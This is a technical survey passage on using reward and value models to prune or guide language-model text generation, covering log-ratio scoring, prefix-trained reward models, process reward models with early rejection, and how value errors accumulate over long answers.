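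The standard errors are about 2.9 points. The tree with the log-ratio clearly beats the tree with the reward model up to 384 tokens, but the advantage disappears at 768. Some of the benefit may come from using a second scorer with different errors, since GPT-4 also tends to prefer complete answers picked by the log-ratio. The tree clearly adds to that benefit only at 384 tokens. With a second DPO model, the tree was ahead at all four lengths, by 2 to 6 points.

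The method needs a tuned model together with its untuned version, and a poorly tuned pair gives poor scores. Qiu and colleagues also note that the log-ratio can only compare prefixes of equal length. They estimate that scoring takes about as much compute as generating the text, because the scoring models are as large as the language model. On Flux, by contrast, a call to PickScore takes about 2% of the compute of one denoising step.

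### Training on prefixes

Rashid and colleagues instead train the reward model directly on prefixes, using existing human comparisons. They cut both answers in a pair to the same number of tokens, assume that the preferred answer has the better beginning, and apply the usual loss. They repeat this for every prefix length.

Many of these labels are wrong in the sense that the two beginnings are equally good, or that the worse answer began better. The errors average out with enough data. Rashid and colleagues prove that, in the limit, the difference between two prefixes' scores gives the probability that the first belongs to the preferred answer:

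$$\operatorname{sigmoid}\big(r(x, y_{\le i}) - r(x, y'_{\le j})\big) = P(y \text{ preferred to } y' \mid x, y_{\le i}, y'_{\le j}).$$

A single score per prefix can't always satisfy this equation, though. Suppose prefix A leads to a brilliant answer or a terrible one with equal probability, while B and C lead to ordinary answers, and people prefer C's answer to B's 73% of the time. A's answer beats B's or C's about half the time, so A would need the same score as both, which is impossible because C needs a higher score than B. Training then produces compromise scores, and prefixes with very uncertain endings are the hardest to score.

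The probabilities also describe how the answers in the preference data continue, which may differ from how the language model in the search would continue them. In tests on three datasets with two language models, guiding generation token by token with such a reward model gave better results than two earlier guidance methods and similar results to fine-tuning the language model. These tests measure the finished answers, so they don't show how well the reward model would rank prefixes for pruning.

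#### Learning the final reward

The closest text counterpart to self-distillation for images is to have the language model write many complete answers, score them, and train a network to predict the final score from each prefix. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) describes this as a popular recent approach. As with images, the ideal result is the value function.

This training uses the same language model as the search, unlike the human comparisons. But the same prefix can lead to many different final scores, and each label is only one of them, so the labels are noisy even with a perfect reward model. A deterministic image sampler doesn't add this noise. A text value model should therefore need more examples, or several completions of each prefix, to reach the same accuracy.

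Sun and colleagues expect reward models trained this way to be much more accurate for pruning, and suggest the experiment as future work. It would directly test how much Speculative Rejection loses by using an unmodified reward model.

### Process reward models

Process reward models (PRMs), used for mathematical reasoning, score each step of a solution, so they are trained on unfinished solutions. Some PRMs learn from people who mark each step as right or wrong. Others, such as Math-Shepherd, get labels by completing the solution from a given step several times and checking how often the final answer is correct. Only the labels from completions estimate the value function, because a step that people mark as right may not help solve the problem.

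Beam search is a typical way to search with a PRM. It writes the next step of each partial solution, or beam, scores the steps, keeps the best quarter of the beams, and continues each of those in four ways. Cheshmi and colleagues save computation by scoring each step after its first 32, 64 or 128 tokens, dropping three quarters of the beams, and finishing the step only for the rest.

They report a correlation of 0.78 between the PRM's score after 32 tokens and its score for the complete step, and above 0.9 after 64 tokens. Under their own token-sum model, a correlation of 0.78 after 32 tokens implies a step of about 53 tokens, so the step is already about 60% complete. Even the score at the end of the step is only a partial score for the whole solution. The correlations show that a PRM can score a step before it ends, but not that its early scores predict which solutions will be correct.

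#### Does early rejection keep the accuracy?

Cheshmi and colleagues state that early rejection reduces compute by a factor of 1.4 to 9 without loss of accuracy, but their detailed results are less uniform. The table shows results on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with 16 beams and the Math-Shepherd PRM. Compute is in units of $10^{18}$ operations.

| Beams scored after | Llama-3.2-3B accuracy | Compute | Qwen2.5-3B accuracy | Compute |
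|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete step | 49.1% | 33 | 54.1% | 65 |
| 32 tokens | 44.6% | 27 | 51.4% | 56 |
| 64 tokens | 48.7% | 23 | 55.6% | 42 |
| 128 tokens | 48.7% | 19 | 60.4% | 33 |

Scoring after 32 tokens lowers Llama's score by 4.5 points and saves only 17% of the compute. With four beams, the loss is 6.6 points. Scoring after 64 tokens causes nearly no loss in the first setting, but the loss with four beams is still 4.2 points. The savings are largest in small searches. On SAT-MATH, a set of exam questions, compute fell by a factor of almost nine with eight beams but by less than two with 64 beams, using the same models.

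Scoring later saves more computation, even though every beam runs longer before the cut. Cheshmi and colleagues explain that a more reliable score lets fewer weak beams through, and that weak beams tend to run long. It is harder to explain why Qwen's accuracy rises by 6 points when the PRM scores 128 tokens instead of the complete step, since a complete step should give the PRM at least as much information. Either Math-Shepherd scores Qwen's complete steps inaccurately, or the two searches differ in something other than when the PRM scores the beams.

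Quamar and colleagues also used a PRM in their blockwise search on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Averaged over eight language models, GPT-4.1 preferred the search's answers to the model's ordinary ones 64% of the time, compared with 55% for best-of-30. This may overstate the gain in reasoning. The search identifies steps by their numbering, and the instructions to GPT-4.1 favour numbered steps and longer answers when both solutions are correct, so a search that found better-formatted answers would also have scored well.

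#### A guarantee and its assumptions

The theory in the paper by Cheshmi and colleagues bounds the probability of dropping the best of $N$ beams:

$$P(\text{best beam dropped}) \le (N-1)\, e^{-\Delta^2/(4\sigma^2)}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gap in expected partial score between the best beam and its closest rival, and $\sigma$ measures the noise. The proof bounds the chance that noise lifts a given rival above the best beam, then adds up the bounds for all $N-1$ rivals.

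The paper concludes that the risk falls exponentially as the prefix gets longer, although the length doesn't appear in the formula. The token-sum model provides the link, because after $\tau$ tokens the gap between two beams is proportional to $\tau$ and the noise to $\sqrt{\tau}$, so $\Delta^2/\sigma^2$ grows in proportion to $\tau$. This holds only if a PRM's score behaves like a sum of independent contributions from each token, which is doubtful because the scores in the variance example jump up and down.

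With 16 beams, the gap must be more than 3.3 times the noise for the bound to fall below 1, and more than 4.8 times for it to fall below 5%. The closest rival will rarely be that far behind. The bound is also too pessimistic, because it counts the best beam as lost whenever a single rival overtakes it, even though the search keeps four of the 16. More importantly, the proof assumes that the expected partial scores have the same order as the expected final ones. It therefore covers random errors but not systematic ones, such as a PRM consistently underrating solutions that start slowly.

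### How small errors build up

A value model will always be slightly wrong, and a search that uses it often can turn small errors into large ones. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with an alphabet of three letters, a, b and c. The language model picks each letter at random, and an answer of $H$ letters is good if it contains no c. With an exact value function, a search that chooses letter by letter produces every good answer equally often.

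Suppose the value model overrates every prefix that ends in *a* by 10%. The search then picks *a* with probability $1.1/2.1$, or 52.4%, instead of 50%. In an answer of 100 letters, this adds about 2.4 extra *a*'s, which is well within the standard deviation of 5. In an answer of 10,000 letters, it adds about 238, while the standard deviation is only 50, so almost every answer is clearly different from what an exact value function would produce. In general, the damage grows with the error times $\sqrt{H}$, where $H$ is the length of the answer.

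All of these answers are still good, so only their variety suffers. In a second example, the reward itself suffers. The letters are now 0 and 1, the reward is the share of 1s, and the target distribution has 73% 1s. The value model is accurate but one letter late, so its score for a prefix ignores the last letter. Both options for the next letter therefore get the same score, and the search produces 50% 1s, the same as with no guidance.

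Pruning is much less vulnerable to these particular errors. If a search compares whole prefixes of 100 letters, the late value model still counts 99 of them and ranks the prefixes almost perfectly. In the first example, pruning at one checkpoint adds only one error of at most 10%, however long the answer is. Errors build up each time a search acts on the scores, which guided generation does at every token and pruning does only a few times. This is a good reason to prune at a few well-chosen points rather than continuously.

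Search can fall short even with an accurate value function. Rohatgi and colleagues give a case in which methods designed to find the highest reward have exact values but still find lower rewards than a method designed for sampling. As with NARF, ranking candidates by average reward can discard one that has a small chance of an excellent ending.

#### Going back

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* addresses this problem by letting the search erase letters. Its method, VGB, treats all possible prefixes as a tree and moves through it at random. From each prefix, it can add a letter or remove the last one. The probability of adding a letter depends on the language model and the value of the longer prefix, while the probability of removing one depends on the value of the current prefix. In the example with the late value model, the score can't help the search choose a letter, but it reflects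 a bad choice one step later, and the search can then undo it.

If the value model is never wrong by more than a constant factor and the final reward is exact, VGB produces the correct distribution of answers whatever their length. The number of moves in each run grows roughly with the square of the answer's length. Many runs stop at an unfinished answer and have to start again, so the total number of moves grows with the cube.

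TreeBoN's log-ratio avoids the problem differently. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that errors don't build up if an inaccurate value model is still the exact value function of some other reward. A log-ratio between two language models always has this property, but a value network trained by regression generally doesn't, because nothing forces its score for a prefix to be consistent with its scores for that prefix's continuations. This may be one reason values derived from language models seem to guide generation better than separately trained ones, even if they are harder to learn.

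The experiments with VGB are small. In one, a language model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for a Python function, and the researchers measured how far the lengths of the valid test cases were from the correct distribution. The error was 69.8 (standard error 8.0) with VGB and 92.2 (standard error 6.6) with letter-by-letter guidance. There was no clear difference for the types of data in the test cases. Backtracking therefore seems to help where a value model makes systematic errors, but these tests measure how faithfully a method samples, and a search for only the single best answer might gain less.
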